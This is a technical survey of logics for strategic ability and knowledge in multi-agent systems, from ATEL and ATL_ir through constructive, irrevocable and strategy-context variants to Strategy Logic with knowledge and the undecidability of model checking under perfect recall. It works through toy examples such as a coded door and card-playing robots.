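The six deals form a ring in which each deal looks to a like one neighbour and to b like the other. Pooling leaves only the actual deal. "Both know" adds its two neighbours, and "both know that both know" adds the deals two steps away. Common knowledge takes in the whole ring, including both of the conflicting deals, so it fails everywhere. (Jamroga and Ågotnes say that the robots do not both know a winning strategy at ace–king. But by the rules they give, keeping an ace, trading a queen and leaving the ranking alone wins on all three deals that either robot then considers possible.)

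In the queen–king state, robot a does not know what to do, but robot b does. Holding the king, b knows that a has the ace or the queen, and "keep an ace, trade a queen" wins in both cases. If b can give orders, the team wins. If the robots can talk beforehand, pooling what they know is enough. If they must act separately and in silence, they seem to need something closer to common knowledge, and even that may not be enough. For example, suppose a door opens when two people press the same button, 0 or 1. It is common knowledge that "both press 0" works and that "both press 1" works, but they may still press different buttons.

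### Operators for every combination

Jonker's 2003 master's thesis had already added several operators of this kind to ATEL. They covered a strategy that works objectively, one that everyone in the group knows to work, one that is commonly known to work, and one that a particular agent knows to work. A weaker operator covered a strategy that an agent only thinks might work.

Jamroga and van der Hoek's version is more general because any group H can identify the strategy, in any of the three ways. Suppose the owner of the coded door sees the code but a visitor doesn't. The visitor has no strategy that they know will work. But if the code is 0, the owner knows that "press 0" will work for the visitor. The visitor also knows a strategy that will work for the owner, "press the digit you see", which is uniform for the owner.

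Jamroga and Ågotnes use a company and two consultants to show why this is useful. The market cycles through a bad period, a period that favours small firms and an oligopoly. The company cannot tell these apart and has no memory. One consultant recognises only the oligopoly, and the other only the bad period. When the market favours small firms, neither consultant can name a plan that is sure to succeed, but together they can. In a bad period, even joint advice fails if they give it only once, because the company must wait now and produce later but cannot tell the two moments apart. The consultants can still help by telling it to wait and then advising it again.

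Jamroga and van der Hoek also argued that the strategic and epistemic operators should assume agents have the same memory. If agent i's strategies can depend on how often it has pressed a button, but K_i depends only on its current observation, then i can act on information it does not know in the sense of K_i. They therefore proposed the logics ATOL (alternating-time temporal observational logic), for agents with bounded recall, and ATEL-R\*, which also covers perfect recall.

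ATL_ir is much simpler. In Schobbens's definition, ⟨⟨G⟩⟩φ means that G has a uniform strategy that everyone in G knows will work, which is the case X = E and H = G. ATL_ir cannot express that the group could find a strategy by pooling its members' knowledge, or that a consultant could supply one.

ATOL's generality came at the price of a large family of operators. Jamroga and van der Hoek, in *Strategic Ability under Uncertainty*, called their original notation "rather unfortunate" and rewrote it. The rewriting did not remove another limit. Since X can only be D, E or C, ATOL has no operator for the column "both know that both know" in the card table. It would be more economical to build all these notions from one ability operator and some knowledge operators, but an ordinary K_i in front of ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ always produces the de dicto reading. (Huang and van der Meyden later found a way to use ordinary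 knowledge operators by putting strategies into the states.)

### Constructive knowledge

Jamroga and Ågotnes's solution, published in 2007, was to evaluate formulas at sets of states. They call the result Constructive Strategic Logic (CSL), after the constructivist view in mathematics that proving something exists requires producing an example. Each knowledge operator K_i gets a constructive counterpart, written here as 𝕂_i. For a set of states Q, let [Q]_i be the set of all states that i cannot distinguish from some member of Q. The main clauses are:

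- M, Q ⊨ p iff p is true in every state in Q.
- M, Q ⊨ ¬φ iff φ is not true at Q.
- M, Q ⊨ φ ∧ ψ iff both parts are true at Q.
- M, Q ⊨ ⟨⟨G⟩⟩○φ iff G has one uniform memoryless strategy such that, on every run it allows from any state in Q, the next state t satisfies M, {t} ⊨ φ.
- M, Q ⊨ K_iφ iff M, {t} ⊨ φ for every t in [Q]_i.
- M, Q ⊨ 𝕂_iφ iff M, [Q]_i ⊨ φ.

The clauses for □ and U follow the pattern of the one for ○. A formula is true at a state s if it is true at the set {s}. K_i requires the formula that follows it to be true at each state in [Q]_i separately, whereas 𝕂_i requires it to be true at the set [Q]_i as a whole.

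Suppose the actual state at the coded door is c0, so that [{c0}]_i = {c0, c1}. K_i⟨⟨i⟩⟩○open is true because i has a working strategy from each state taken separately, pressing 0 from {c0} and pressing 1 from {c1}. 𝕂_i⟨⟨i⟩⟩○open requires a single strategy that works from all of {c0, c1}. Since i must do the same in both states, the only deterministic strategies are "always press 0", which fails from c1, and "always press 1", which fails from c0, so the formula is false. If the code were on display, [{c0}]_i would be {c0} and 𝕂_i⟨⟨i⟩⟩○open would be true.

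The constructive operators for groups, 𝔻_G, 𝔼_G and ℂ_G, work the same way with the three group relations. They can express everything in ATL_ir, ATOL and Jonker's logic. They can also be nested, so 𝔼_G𝔼_G⟨⟨G⟩⟩○win expresses the column of the card table that ATOL could not. Although the logic is more expressive, model checking is still Δ2P-complete, as for ATL_ir. The algorithm is the same guess-and-delete procedure, except that it checks whether the answer contains all of Q instead of a single state.

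Unlike ordinary modal logic, this semantics evaluates formulas at sets of worlds rather than single worlds, which has odd consequences. Let code0 be true only at c0 and code1 only at c1. Neither formula is true throughout {c0, c1}, so ¬code0 is true at that set and 𝕂_i¬code0 is true at c0. The agent "constructively knows" that the code is not 0 even when it is 0. The disjunction code0 ∨ code1 is true at c0 and at c1 but false at {c0, c1}, because a disjunction holds at a set only if one of its parts does.

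A deeper problem is that two formulas can be equivalent at every single state and still not be interchangeable under 𝕂_i. For any φ, the formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(φ U φ) is equivalent to φ at every single state, because "φ until φ" amounts to "φ now". But the temporal operator requires φ to be checked separately at each state, so 𝕂_i⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(φ U φ) is equivalent to K_iφ. When φ is ⟨⟨i⟩⟩○open, replacing φ with ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(φ U φ) therefore changes the de re claim 𝕂_iφ into the de dicto claim K_iφ.

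Jamroga and Ågotnes anticipate the complaint. They stress that the models are the ones ATEL already used, and that truth at single states is what ultimately matters, since sets of states serve only to interpret the parts of a formula. Formulas that have the same truth value at every set of states can still be substituted for each other. To avoid false "knowledge", they suggest banning negations that stand directly under a constructive operator or are separated from it only by conjunctions. Whatever an agent constructively knows is then true. The language loses no expressive power, because one can replace 𝕂_i¬φ with the equivalent ¬𝕂_iφ, which doesn't suggest false knowledge. They admit that some standard laws of knowledge can't be stated in the restricted language. The restriction removes the strangest formulas, but replacing φ with ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(φ U φ) is still unsafe.

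### The same distinction at single worlds

Sets of states are not the only way to tell the two readings apart. Broersen, Herzig and Troquard, in *A Normal Simulation of Coalition Logic and an Epistemic Extension*, keep ordinary modal semantics and change what a world is. They start from stit logic, a philosophical theory of agency named after the phrase "sees to it that". Each of their worlds is a pair of a state and the action being taken there. The operator [i] means that i's current choice ensures something, and ⟨∅⟩ means that something is true for at least one of the choices available in the current state. The order of the operators now makes the difference:

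- K_i⟨∅⟩[i]○open: i knows that one of its choices opens the door.
- ⟨∅⟩K_i[i]○open: i has a choice such that, if it makes that choice, it knows that the door will open.

At the coded door, i cannot distinguish pressing 0 in c0 from pressing 0 in c1. Pressing 0 in c1 locks the door, so i does not know that pressing 0 opens it. Nor does i know that pressing 1 opens it, so only the first formula is true. Broersen and colleagues give the example of a blind woman, Ann, and a lamp. If Ann has a button that leaves the lamp on regardless of its previous state, both formulas hold for "the lamp is on". If she has a toggle switch, she knows that one of her choices will leave the lamp on, but not which one.

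Their logic has a complete set of axioms, but it covers only single steps and the knowledge of individuals. They note that longer plans would require worlds that each pair a state with a whole strategy.

Broersen and colleagues also object to how ATEL's successors use action names. Suppose someone renames Ann's toggling "put the lamp on" where the lamp is off and "put the lamp off" where it is on. The renaming changes nothing about Ann, but these logics require an agent to have the same action names in states that look the same to it, so the model would now have to let Ann tell the two states apart. Action names therefore carry information about what an agent can deliberately do. Ann can flip a switch, but she can't choose "put the lamp on" as such. Stit models also need this information, and represent it in the relation that determines which state–action pairs the agent can distinguish.

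### Knowing how as a basic operator

Other logicians take "knows how" as a basic operator and ask what laws it obeys. Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, proposed such a logic for a single agent pursuing a goal, drawing on philosophy, linguistics and automated planning. It does not cover uses of the phrase such as knowing how a computer works, which is knowledge of an explanation. The slides of *2018 KR Tutorial 1* (2018) trace the names for the underlying idea from van Benthem's "uniform" strategies of 2001 through "knowingly doing" to "knowing how".

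Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, use three operators for a coalition C. K_C is distributed knowledge. S_Cφ means that C has a joint action that makes φ true in the next state whatever the others do. H_Cφ means that a single joint action does this from every state that C, pooling its information, cannot rule out. In the earlier notation, H_Cφ is ⟨⟨C⟩⟩_D(C) ○φ. Two of their axioms are:

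- Strategic negative introspection: ¬H_Cφ → K_C¬H_Cφ.
- Epistemic cooperation: H_C(φ → ψ) → (H_Dφ → H_{C∪D}ψ), if C and D have no members in common.

The introspection axiom means that a coalition that does not know how to achieve φ knows that it does not. The agent at the coded door, for instance, knows that it doesn't know what to press. The axiom depends on the coalition's members pooling their knowledge, and can fail if they don't. At queen–king in the card game, the robots do not both know a winning strategy, but b does not know this, because b considers ace–king possible, where they would both know one.

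A lock with two dials illustrates the cooperation axiom. Ann knows the right setting of one dial and Bob knows the right setting of the other. Ann therefore knows how to make it true that the lock opens if Bob's dial is right, and Bob knows how to set his dial. By the axiom, together they know how to open the lock. To prove the axiom, suppose each coalition carries out its own action. If the two coalitions together cannot rule out a state, neither can rule it out alone, so both actions work in that state. One action guarantees φ → ψ and the other guarantees φ, so ψ follows.

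Fervari, Herzig, Li and Wang (2017), in *Strategically knowing how*, consider plans of several steps for one agent. One of their axioms is Kh Kh φ → Kh φ, which means that if an agent knows how to reach a state where it will know how to achieve φ, it already knows how to achieve φ. The coded door is not a counterexample, because after waiting for someone to set the code, the agent still does not know how to open the door. *Tableaux for the Logic of Strategically Knowing How* (2023) gives a proof method for this logic. The method tests whether a formula can be true by systematically trying to build a model of it.

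The know-how and stit traditions are closely related. *Ability and knowledge* translates the formulas and models of a logic in Naumov and Tao's style into a stit logic with labelled actions, and proves that an extended version of that stit logic is more expressive.

In all these logics, the operator quantifies over strategies implicitly, and formulas cannot name a strategy or an action. Suppose Ann can press only one of two buttons. She may know how to turn on the lamp and know how to turn on the fan without knowing how to turn on both. Then H_a lamp ∧ H_a fan is true but H_a(lamp ∧ fan) is false, because each H_a in the conjunction can rely on a different action, and without names the language cannot require the actions to be the same.

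## Naming strategies and holding them fixed, 2005–2014

The lamp example needed a way to refer to the same action twice. ATL has a related gap, which appears as soon as one ability operator stands inside another:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩□(p ∧ ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩◇q)

Suppose a safe opens only when A and B turn their keys at the same moment. Let p mean that the safe is locked and q that it is open. In ATL the formula is true, because A can keep the safe locked by never turning its key, and at every moment A and B could still open it together. But to open it, A would have to drop the strategy that keeps it locked. If A must stick to that strategy, the formula is false, because the safe cannot open unless A turns its key.

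### Revocable and irrevocable strategies

In *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies* (2007), Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga called ATL's strategies revocable and proposed an irrevocable alternative. In their example, an agent can take a shared resource whenever it likes, but loses it for good one step later. In ATL, the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□⟨⟨a⟩⟩○has is true, which means the agent can make sure that it is always able to get the resource at the next step, but only by waiting forever and never getting it.

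They do not call this reading wrong. Logicians read ∃x(x = 1 ∧ ∃x x = 0) the same way, with the second ∃x overriding the first, and the reading suits agents that merely intend to follow a plan. But in game theory a strategy is a complete plan for the rest of the game, and an engineer who installs a controller expects it to run the same program throughout.

Their logic IATL has the syntax of ATL but changes the model during evaluation. Let M†f be the model M with each agent in G restricted, in every state, to the action that the memoryless strategy f assigns it. Then M, q ⊨ ⟨⟨G⟩⟩○φ if and only if G has an f such that M†f, s ⊨ φ for every state s that can follow q in M†f. ATL's clause is the same except that it evaluates φ in M. In IATL, an inner operator gives no new choice to agents that have already committed, so one can delete those agents from the operator. The formula about the safe becomes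 ⟨⟨A⟩⟩□(p ∧ ⟨⟨B⟩⟩◇q). Once all agents have committed, a single run remains and further ability operators have no effect.

ATL loses two convenient properties when agents commit to their strategies. One is that memory makes no difference when agents see everything. With commitment, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○⟨⟨a⟩⟩○has is true for an agent that can wait once and then take the resource. A memoryless agent must either wait forever or take the resource at once, in which case it has lost it again by the second step.

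The other loss is that merging states that satisfy the same ATL formulas, which verifiers often do to shrink a model, can change the answer under IATL. The counterexample of Ågotnes and colleagues can be pictured as two identical rooms. Agent 2 picks a room, and agent 1 then decides whether to switch on the light there. If agent 1 has committed to light in the left room and darkness in the right, agent 2 can bring about either. A model with one state for both rooms satisfies the same ATL formulas, but in it agent 1's commitment alone determines whether the light is on, so agent 2 has no influence.

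Ågotnes and colleagues originally placed the complexity of model checking IATL between NP and Δ2P. A note on their paper now limits this result to formulas in which negation applies only to atomic propositions. This is probably because a negated ability operator means "every strategy fails", and under commitment, whether they all fail depends on which strategies the outer operators have already fixed.

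### Supposing that an agent commits

Two years earlier, van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge had used a similar update to express counterfactuals in *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning* (2005). Their logic CATL adds formulas C_i(σ, φ), which mean that φ would hold if agent i committed to σ. The term σ names a memoryless strategy, and the model specifies which one. To evaluate the formula, one deletes every transition in which i departs from that strategy, keeps all the states, and evaluates φ in the resulting model.

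They illustrate it with three agents and a cargo rocket in London. Agent 1 can load, unload or fly; agent 2 can unload or fly; and agent 3 can load or refuel. If one agent loads while another unloads, the cargo stays where it is. Agents 2 and 3 cannot guarantee that the cargo reaches Paris, because agent 1 can unload whenever agent 3 loads. But C_1(idle, ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩◇paris) is true, because the other two could deliver the cargo if agent 1 committed to doing nothing.

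The formula supplies the strategy, so the model checker does not have to search for one, and model checking takes polynomial time. CATL can also express that two named strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player would do better by switching alone. It cannot express that an equilibrium exists, except by listing names for all the strategies in one fixed model. As Ågotnes and colleagues point out, nothing in CATL connects the strategy that makes ⟨⟨i⟩⟩φ true to a name σ.

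Naming every strategy would still not reproduce ATL's operator. Van der Hoek and colleagues describe an agent that, one step from now, will be able to choose between staying alive and dying. In ATL the agent can reach a state where both options are open, but after it commits to any strategy, only one option remains.

### Strategy contexts

An intermediate rule between these extremes has agents keep their strategies until the formula gives them new ones. In *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts*, Laroussinie and Markey (2014) evaluate each formula relative to a context, a record of the strategies chosen so far. The operator ⟨·G·⟩ picks new strategies for the members of G, which replace any they had. All other agents in the context keep theirs. A separate operator removes agents from the context, after which they may do anything.

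| Logic | After A has chosen, an operator for B alone | After A has chosen, an operator for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | A is free to do anything | A chooses again |
| IATL | A keeps its strategy | A keeps its strategy |
| ATL with strategy contexts | A keeps its strategy | A chooses again |

One of their examples is a server S that controls a resource for several clients. The server should never let two clients in at once, and each client should always have a way to get access eventually. With contexts, this is

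⟨·S·⟩□(no two clients have access ∧ for each client i, ⟨·i·⟩◇access_i).

ATL cannot express the second condition well. ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇access_i would require client i to be able to gain access even against a hostile server, and ⟨⟨S,i⟩⟩◇access_i would let the server abandon the policy that keeps the other clients out. The context keeps the server's policy fixed while client i looks for a strategy that gains access.

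The added power makes model checking harder. For agents with perfect information and perfect recall, each further level of nested strategy operators adds another exponential to the complexity. With memoryless strategies, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

### Granting and revoking actions

*I Would If I Could*, from April 2026, presents two logics, ATL-D and its epistemic version ATEL-D, in which updates can add options as well as remove them, whereas a commitment can only remove them. In ATL-D, [φ : α → G]⁺ψ means that ψ would hold if the agents in G gained the action α in every state where φ is true. Replacing the plus with a minus revokes the action, except where the agent would have no action left. Revoking covers much of what earlier work on "social laws" did by banning certain actions in certain states.

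In ATEL-D such updates also change what agents know. Agents know which actions they have, so an agent that gains an action only where φ is true learns whether φ is true. Formally, for each agent i that is in G or that the formula lists as informed, the update removes the links in ∼_i between states where φ is true and states where it is false.

In the running example, two robots have to carry an oxygen tank from the salon to Bob's room, one step to the right. They must move in the same direction, and robot 2 can only go left. Robot 1 cannot tell the salon from the balcony, from which they would have to go left. Robot 2 cannot tell the salon from Bob's room. If robot 2 is given the action "right" only in the salon, and robot 1 is informed of this condition, both can work out where they are and reach Bob's room in one step. Both know in advance that this change would work, so either could request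 it. Giving robot 2 the action everywhere would not help, because robot 1 would learn nothing from it and still not know which way to go.

Model checking is P-complete for ATL-D and Δ2P-complete for ATEL-D, the same as without updates. Finding a suitable update is harder than checking a given one. Deciding whether some update up to a given size achieves a goal is NP-complete, even without knowledge operators.

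### Strategy Logic

A context holds one current strategy per agent and gives it no name. Strategy Logic (SL) has variables for strategies, so a formula can return to an earlier strategy or compare two of them. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced a first version for games with two players. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, proposed the more general logic that most later work builds on. It separates choosing a strategy from assigning it:

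- ⟨⟨x⟩⟩φ: there is a strategy x such that φ.
- xφ: for every strategy x, φ.
- (a, x)φ: φ holds when agent a follows x.

With two agents a and b who see everything, ATL's ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇p becomes ⟨⟨x⟩⟩y(a, x)(b, y)◇p. The formula for "there is a Nash equilibrium" needs the separate binding step. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be temporal formulas for the goals of agents 1 and 2:

⟨⟨x⟩⟩⟨⟨y⟩⟩( (⟨⟨z⟩⟩(1, z)(2, y)γ₁ → (1, x)(2, y)γ₁) ∧ (⟨⟨w⟩⟩(1, x)(2, w)γ₂ → (1, x)(2, y)γ₂) )

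The first half means that if agent 1 could reach its goal by switching to some z while agent 2 keeps y, then it already reaches its goal with x. The second half is the same for agent 2. Suppose each agent presses 0 or 1 once. If both want the buttons to match, the formula is true, with "press 0" for x and for y. If agent 1 wants a match and agent 2 a mismatch, it is false, because whoever loses could have won by pressing the other button. (Strategies here are deterministic, so an agent cannot toss a coin.)

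Such formulas can be parts of larger ones. In *MCMAS-SLK*, Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues (2014) express in a formula that a fair procedure for cutting a cake exists. The formula begins with ⟨⟨x⟩⟩, where x is a strategy for the environment, which cuts the cake and hands out the pieces. It then requires that the agents have at least one equilibrium under x, and that every such equilibrium gives each agent a fair share.

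### Adding knowledge

Strategy variables offer a simple way to separate the two readings of "i knows that it has a strategy". For the coded door they are:

- De dicto: K_i⟨⟨x⟩⟩(i, x)○open
- De re: ⟨⟨x⟩⟩K_i(i, x)○open

No constructive operators or sets of states are necessary, since the order of K_i and the quantifier makes the difference. In the de re formula, however, K_i applies to a formula in which x is free, meaning that the quantifier for x stands further out. A logic that forbids this cannot express the de re reading in this way. Three epistemic versions from this period differ on exactly this point, as well as on what the variables stand for. (Another, which Huang and van der Meyden published in 2014, records strategies in the global state.)

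| Logic | What a variable stands for | Uniform? | Can K_i apply to formulas with free strategy variables? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAPI | A rule by which agents pick memoryless strategies | Yes, for each agent separately | Yes, but all quantifiers stand at the front |
| Belardinelli's logic | A strategy for one particular agent, based on global states | No | Yes |
| SLK | A memoryless strategy | Yes, for all agents that use the variable | No |

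Schnoor introduced QAPI (quantified ATL with probabilism and incomplete information) in a 2010 technical report, *Explicit Strategies and Quantification for ATL with Incomplete Information and Probabilistic Games*, and explained its design in a 2013 conference paper, *Quantified Epistemic and Probabilistic ATL*. QAPI's variables range over "strategy choices". A strategy choice assigns each agent a uniform memoryless strategy for each state and goal, and the strategy is the same in states the agent cannot tell apart. This gives agents a little memory. For example, the agent at the coded door might see the code on its way in but forget it before reaching the keypad. No single uniform memoryless strategy works for both codes, but the agent can choose "always press 0" or "always press 1" while it still sees the code, and then stick to that choice.

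The formula ⟨⟨G : S⟩⟩φ means that φ holds if G follows S, whatever the other agents do. Subscripts and superscripts can add a minimum probability and a level of information. The de re reading is ∃S K_i⟨⟨i : S⟩⟩○open. In the same way, QAPI can express Jamroga and van der Hoek's operators for strategies that another group identifies. They had found that putting an ordinary knowledge operator in front of an ability operator was not enough, but it is enough in QAPI because the strategy quantifier comes before both.

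The de dicto reading would need a quantifier behind K_i, which QAPI rules out. Schnoor argues that quantifiers behind temporal or knowledge operators produce the puzzles of the previous section, such as an agent that gains a strategy just by waiting for someone to set the code. To avoid this, one could require the members of the group to know that the chosen strategy works. But Schnoor proves that, for goals that don't refer to the past, the quantifier can then move in front of □ without changing the meaning:

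□∃S K⟨⟨G : S⟩⟩φ is equivalent to ∃S □K⟨⟨G : S⟩⟩φ,

where K stands for "everyone in G knows" or for common knowledge in G. The equivalence fails for distributed knowledge. Suppose a sees only the bit x, b sees only the bit y, and the goal is for each to play the bit that the other one sees. By pooling their information they could always identify a pair of strategies that works, but no strategy choice works at every moment, because each of them would have to act on a bit it cannot see.

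Huang and van der Meyden object that QAPI cannot naturally express "i knows that it has a winning response to every strategy of j". This limitation matters because such de dicto knowledge can be a good reason to seek advice.

Belardinelli (2014), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies*, allows a strategy quantifier to come before or after a knowledge operator. The formula ∃x_iφ both chooses a strategy for agent i and assigns it, without a separate binding operator. But strategies depend on global states, and Belardinelli describes the logic as naive in the same sense as ATEL. In the paper's example, A secretly chooses 0 or 1, then B chooses, and B wins if the numbers differ. After A's choice, K_B∃y_B○win_B is true, since B has a winning move in either case. Belardinelli reports that ∃y_BK_B○win_B is false, because B does not know which move wins. That is the intended result, but the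 formula is true under the paper's definitions, because the strategy "play 1 if A chose 0, and 0 if A chose 1" is a function of the global state and wins in both of the states that B considers possible. Putting the quantifier before the knowledge operator therefore yields de re knowledge only if strategies are uniform.

### SLK

Čermák and colleagues do require uniformity. Their logic SLK extends SL with K_a, D_G and C_G. An assignment χ records which strategy each variable stands for and which strategy each agent follows. The two main clauses are:

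- χ, s ⊨ ⟨⟨x⟩⟩φ if and only if φ is true at s when x stands for some memoryless strategy that is uniform for every agent that φ binds to x.
- χ, s ⊨ (a, x)φ if and only if φ is true at s when agent a follows the strategy that x stands for.

Knowledge operators in SLK have their usual meaning but apply only to sentences, which are formulas with no free variables and no agents left without a strategy. SLK therefore allows the de dicto formula for the coded door and forbids the de re one, the reverse of QAPI. Čermák and colleagues introduce the restriction for simplicity and say that lifting it is not a problem. Huang and van der Meyden note that it seems to prevent SLK from expressing what an agent knows about the effects of its own strategy. The 2026 logic SLK_p of He and colleagues lifts the restriction. In SLK_p, K_aφ is true if φ holds, under the current assignment, in every state that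 agent a considers possible.

In SLK, every agent, including opponents, must follow a uniform memoryless strategy. Suppose a burglar without memory stands at the two-press door in state a, where the door opens if they press 0 and then 1. The SLK formula y(burglar, y)□¬open is true, because "always 0" and "always 1" both lock the door. But a burglar who presses buttons at random may well get in. ATL_ir accounts for such a burglar because it restricts only the strategies of the group whose ability is in question. A security proof in SLK therefore covers fewer attacks than a similar proof in ATL_ir.

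The same feature affects how SLK models chance. The environment is an agent, so if it represents a coin, the coin must land the same way whenever the system returns to the same global state. Huang and van der Meyden conclude that modelling nondeterminism through the environment, though common, does not work in SLK. SLK_p solves both problems by allowing several next states for a joint action and by adding an operator (a, ?), which releases agent a from its strategy. In SLK_p, (burglar, ?)A□¬open is false at state a, as it should be. QAPI lets the specifier choose whether an opponent must play uniformly, by giving it a strategy variable, or may do anything, by giving it none.

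### One variable for two agents

The clause for ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ needs the words "every agent that φ binds to x" only because strategies are uniform and agents can share a variable. In ⟨⟨x⟩⟩(a, x)(b, x)φ, both agents follow x but may see different things. If x had to be uniform for only one of them, the other might have to react to something hidden from it. SLK therefore requires x to be uniform for both. If a cannot tell s from t and b cannot tell t from u, then x must prescribe the same action in all three states. In general, x must prescribe a single action across all states connected by a chain in which some agent using x cannot tell each state from the next. The same chains define common knowledge. The action must also be legal for every agent that uses x, so agents with no common action in such a set of states cannot share a strategy.

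On the circular track, robot 1 cannot distinguish position 0 from position 2, and robot 2 cannot distinguish 0 from 1. A strategy that is uniform for both robots must therefore choose the same action in all three positions, so the only such strategies are "always push" and "always wait".

Because the requirement depends on which bindings occur in the formula, a binding can matter even if it does no work. With the carriage at 0, the formula

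⟨⟨x⟩⟩⟨⟨y⟩⟩(1, x)(2, y)◇□pos1

is true: robot 1 pushes on red and waits on blue, robot 2 always waits, and the carriage moves to position 1 and stays there. Now replace (1, x)(2, y)◇□pos1 with (1, x)(2, y)◇□pos1 ∧ (2, x)true. The added part is true under any strategy, but it binds robot 2 to x, so x must now be "always push" or "always wait". Neither can bring the carriage to position 1 and keep it there, whatever uniform memoryless strategy robot 2 follows, so the new formula is false.

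One can object that such bindings are artificial. The obvious use for a shared variable is to state that several agents run the same program. But a program maps an agent's observations to actions, whereas a strategy in SLK maps global states to actions. Two network nodes that both run "transmit if you hold the token" behave differently whenever only one of them holds it, but two agents that share a variable in SLK must always take the same action. In the equilibrium and cake-cutting formulas, each variable belongs to a single agent, so these formulas never need such bindings. QAPI avoids the problem by giving each member of a group its own uniform strategy, and Belardinelli's logic does so by tying each variable to one agent.

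## Agents that remember: undecidability and the decidable cases, from 2011

Agents in SLK have no memory, and agents in QAPI have very little. That may be enough to model a simple controller, but not an attacker. Suppose a sender protects a secret bit m with a random bit r. It first transmits r, and later transmits 1 if m and r differ or 0 if they are equal. Each transmission alone is compatible with both values of m, so an eavesdropper without memory never learns the secret, but one who remembers r can work out m when the second bit arrives. A check that assumes memoryless eavesdroppers would therefore wrongly pass the protocol.

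An analyst can add memory to the states, as Schobbens recommended, but must then decide in advance what an attacker might find useful to remember. Perfect recall makes that decision unnecessary. Maubert and Murano (2018) point out in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* that it is also the usual assumption in logics of knowledge and time and in distributed synthesis, the automatic construction of programs for the parts of a distributed system. Most of the results below also assume that agents can count steps, as the earlier definition of uniform perfect-recall strategies did.

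An agent with perfect recall has infinitely many strategies, which makes verification difficult. For a single agent with a goal to reach, the problem is manageable because an algorithm can track the set of states the agent considers possible, and a model with n states has at most 2ⁿ such sets. Berthon, Maubert and colleagues (2020), in *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information*, credit John Reif with showing that this problem takes exponential time in the worst case, compared with polynomial time under perfect information. In a team of two, each agent's best action may depend on what the other has seen, on what the other thinks the first has seen, and so on, and there is no such bound on what an algorithm must track.

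### Two agents and a Turing machine

Alur and colleagues announced that model checking ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall is undecidable, but their source was a personal communication from Yannakakis in 1997. Many authors repeated the claim before Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published a proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

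Their proof uses Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an unlimited tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will ever halt. Dima and Ţiplea turn any machine M into a finite model with three agents in which the formula

⟨⟨{1, 2}⟩⟩□ok

is true at the initial state exactly when M, started on an empty tape, never halts. An algorithm that could check this one formula in every model would therefore solve the halting problem.

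A state of a finite model cannot hold an unlimited tape, so in the construction each run tracks a single spot on the tape, either a cell or the gap between two neighbouring cells. The tape's contents are spread over all the runs that are possible at a given time. Each run alternates between two waiting states, G and T, until agent 3 picks its spot. If agent 3 stops the run at its first visit to G, the run tracks cell 1. Stopping it at the first T gives gap 1, stopping it at the second G gives cell 2, and so on.

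Agent 1 sees only whether the run is in G, and agent 2 sees only whether it is in T. The runs for cell 1 and gap 1 have both visited G once, at the same moment, so agent 1 cannot tell them apart. The runs for gap 1 and cell 2 have both visited T once, so agent 2 cannot tell those apart. This gives a chain that grows for as long as agent 3 can keep waiting:

cell 1 ∼₁ gap 1 ∼₂ cell 2 ∼₁ gap 2 ∼₂ cell 3 ∼₁ …

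Once a run has left the waiting states, agents 1 and 2 never see anything new, so they can tell cell 1 from cell 3 only by remembering how often they saw G or T.

The proposition ok is true everywhere except in an error state, and all actions but the right ones lead there. Suppose the head is on cell 2, which contains a, and the machine is in state q. The rule for this case is to write a′, change to state q′ and move right. Two steps of the model then simulate one step of the machine. (Any agent that the table does not mention does nothing.)

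| Run | Before | First step | In between | Second step | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | a, head in state q | Agent 1 names the move | a′ | | a′ |
| Gap 2 | empty | Agent 1 names the move | the move, in transit | Agent 2 names the move | empty |
| Cell 3 | b | | b | Agent 2 names the move | b, head in state q′ |

In the run for cell 2, agent 1 can avoid the error only by naming the machine's next move. Since its strategy is uniform, it must do the same in gap 2, which then holds the move in transit. In the second step, agent 2 can avoid the error in gap 2 only by naming the move again. It must then do the same in cell 3, which places the head there. For moves to the left, the agents swap roles.

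The agents cannot depart from M's computation without causing an error. For example, if agent 2 placed a head on cell 3 when no move was in transit, it would have to take the same action in gap 2, where it would cause an error. If M halts, it has no rule for the cell under the head, so every action in that run leads to the error state. (A separate run marks the left edge of the tape, and trying to move past the edge counts as halting.) If M never halts, the agents can avoid the error forever by simulating M and naming its moves.

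Dima and Ţiplea attribute the undecidability to the way the two agents' observations interlock. These strategies are easy to compute, so their complexity is not the cause. Dima and Ţiplea add that the construction also works for subjective ability. The undecidability does not depend on □ either, since Berthon and colleagues note that even ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩◇p, which means only that two agents can reach a goal, is undecidable.

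### Common knowledge without strategies

Chains of this kind also define common knowledge, and they can cause undecidability even in a logic without strategy operators. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions*, cite the earlier result that model checking LTL with common knowledge is undecidable under perfect recall. The operator C_G refers to every history on a chain, however long, and "until" lets a formula follow the chain for an unlimited time.

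With knowledge operators for individuals only, the problem is decidable but non-elementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2 to the power 2 to the power n, bounds the running time for all formulas. A formula with three nested knowledge operators can refer only to histories within three links of the actual one, but each level of nesting greatly increases the computation needed to track what agents know about each other's knowledge.

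A logic is easier to handle when ○ ("next") is its only temporal operator. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, study such a logic, whose models also specify which agents know whose strategies, who knows that they know, and so on. They prove that model checking is decidable for formulas without common knowledge, because only a bounded part of this information can affect whether a given formula is true.

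### Agents in order of what they see

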